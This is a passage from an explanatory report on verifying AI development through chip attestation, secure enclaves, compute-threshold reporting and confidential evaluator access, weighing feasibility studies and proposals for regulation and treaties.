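| Contributors' agreement to hand over records after a mistake | Part of the CalTrain research design |
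| Split keys in escrow for a later audit of training data | Standard cryptography, but apparently no public example in AI |
| Snapshots of the weights that chips hash and report during training | Proposal that needs research |
| Several governments' signatures before a large run can start | Speculative |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the last two. In the first, a proposal by Shavit, a chip's firmware would save snapshots of the weights during training and store their hashes or send them to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later compare these with the logs of a sample of chips. In the second, a run could start only after every required party had signed. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one stopped responding.

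### Enclaves in regulation and treaties

Enclaves could also give governments evidence they now lack. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which can create systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 feasibility study, notes that regulators depend on developers to report these figures themselves. An attested training program could count the operations and sign the total without revealing the model's design.

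The study lists two other claims that an enclave might support. The first is that a safety evaluation gave a particular result, as in the confidential benchmark runs described earlier. The second, that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset, is hard to prove. A program can compare the hash of every training record with the hashes of the prohibited ones, but changing a comma in a record changes its hash, so the program would miss it. A search by meaning would catch more copies but would also flag many innocent texts. Prohibited material could also get in through a base model that somebody else trained.

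The study rates this kind of attestation as a strong fit for domestic regulation and company self-regulation, but as useful only with caveats for treaties. It says the technology needs more research before governments can use it against determined cheats, partly because of the single-GPU limit noted earlier, which is now out of date. It rates physical inspections as ready now, though they are labor-intensive and can't monitor a data centre continuously.

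It also argues that hardware for treaties doesn't have to be unbreakable. Its standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections. A state that attacks its own chips should leave traces that inspectors can find, and probing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. That standard is reasonable for a meter on every chip but less reassuring for attestation, since a cheat with a signing key from one machine may be able to forge the report that matters.

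The September study, *Beyond Training*, applies a similar scale to the governance of finished models. Of its 20 mechanisms, 15 use technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. "Currently deployable" on this scale means only that the underlying technology is available, not necessarily that the whole mechanism works. Both studies come from one researcher, Samar Ansari, and the ratings are judgments. A second person rated seven of the September mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

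*Beyond Training* also raises a problem with the compute threshold. Developers can make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A signed count of training operations could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) makes a more hopeful case for monitoring models in use. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Gloria Z proposes that every request to a model pass through an attested program that applies safety filters, controls access and writes a summary of the workload to a public log. An auditor could check, without reading anybody's chats, that this program was running. Apple,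 Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use enclaves to market their products as private, so companies have a commercial reason to build much of what an auditor would need.

The proposal's biggest gap is that an attestation covers one virtual machine, and the host can start another one beside it. Let a data centre have *N* chips that each perform *r* operations a second, and let the operator hide a share *s* of the work. The time it needs to complete *C* hidden operations is

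*t* = *C* / (*s* *N* *r*).

Gloria Z considers 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. An operator using a hidden 1% of that capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take a little over three years. Enforcing the lower limit would therefore require accounting for well over 99% of the site's computing power.

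Inspectors could check power use and network traffic for signs of hidden work. They could have a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights it is supposed to hold, since a GPU that had loaded something else might not return the result in time. They could also rerun a random sample of the declared work. Gloria Z thinks a combination of these checks might be enough but says there is no settled design.

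Trust in the chip makers may be even harder to arrange. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports without the chip. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Chip designs that anyone can inspect would help, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish them for security components. However, an open design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to that design.

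*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that enclaves and chip attestation could make releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, safer than restricting access to them. This might work for large models that need a data centre, but someone who runs a small model on a home computer has no reason to use an enclave.

### Letting people in under confidentiality

A developer can also show its secrets to a few trusted people who agree to keep them confidential. METR and the British and American government institutes already get this kind of access sometimes, though the amount varies.

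Such evaluators can weigh evidence that no signed statement would convey, but everyone else has to trust their judgment, and the developer may insist on redacting parts of what the evaluators publish. An outsider can check the signature on an attested test, but learns only the answer to a question that someone thought of beforehand.

People with broad access can change their questions as they find clues, as the successful teams did in the auditing game, and can ask an engineer why a file is missing. They seem better suited to an open-ended search than a fixed program in an enclave, at least while the developer and the data owners are willing to let them in.

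In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and require risk assessments and outside testing. Permanent evaluators could inspect a training run while it was under way, before anyone deleted its data. They might also grow close to the laboratory's staff, so it would matter who paid them and who could dismiss them.

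The EU already has rules for outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider any contracts these experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must protect business secrets and follow security protocols, and developers can object to an expert who lacks the required independence. These precautions are sensible, but they may shrink a small pool of candidates, since many people who know how to examine frontier models have recently worked with the companies that make them.

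When a company faces a fine, the regulation also lets its named outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted file, including secret evidence, but they may not pass it on to the company. An agreement on training data could use the same idea. For example, a hospital might let two radiologists examine its scans on its own premises and report only whether the labels were sound.

A redacted report can also give the public something to check. Before publishing, the evaluator and the developer could sign a hash of the full report combined with a long random number. If a court or regulator later obtained the full report and the number, it could confirm that nobody had changed the hidden parts.

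Evaluators inside a laboratory still can't see pooled data that the developer can't read, unless the agreement with the data owners gives them that right.
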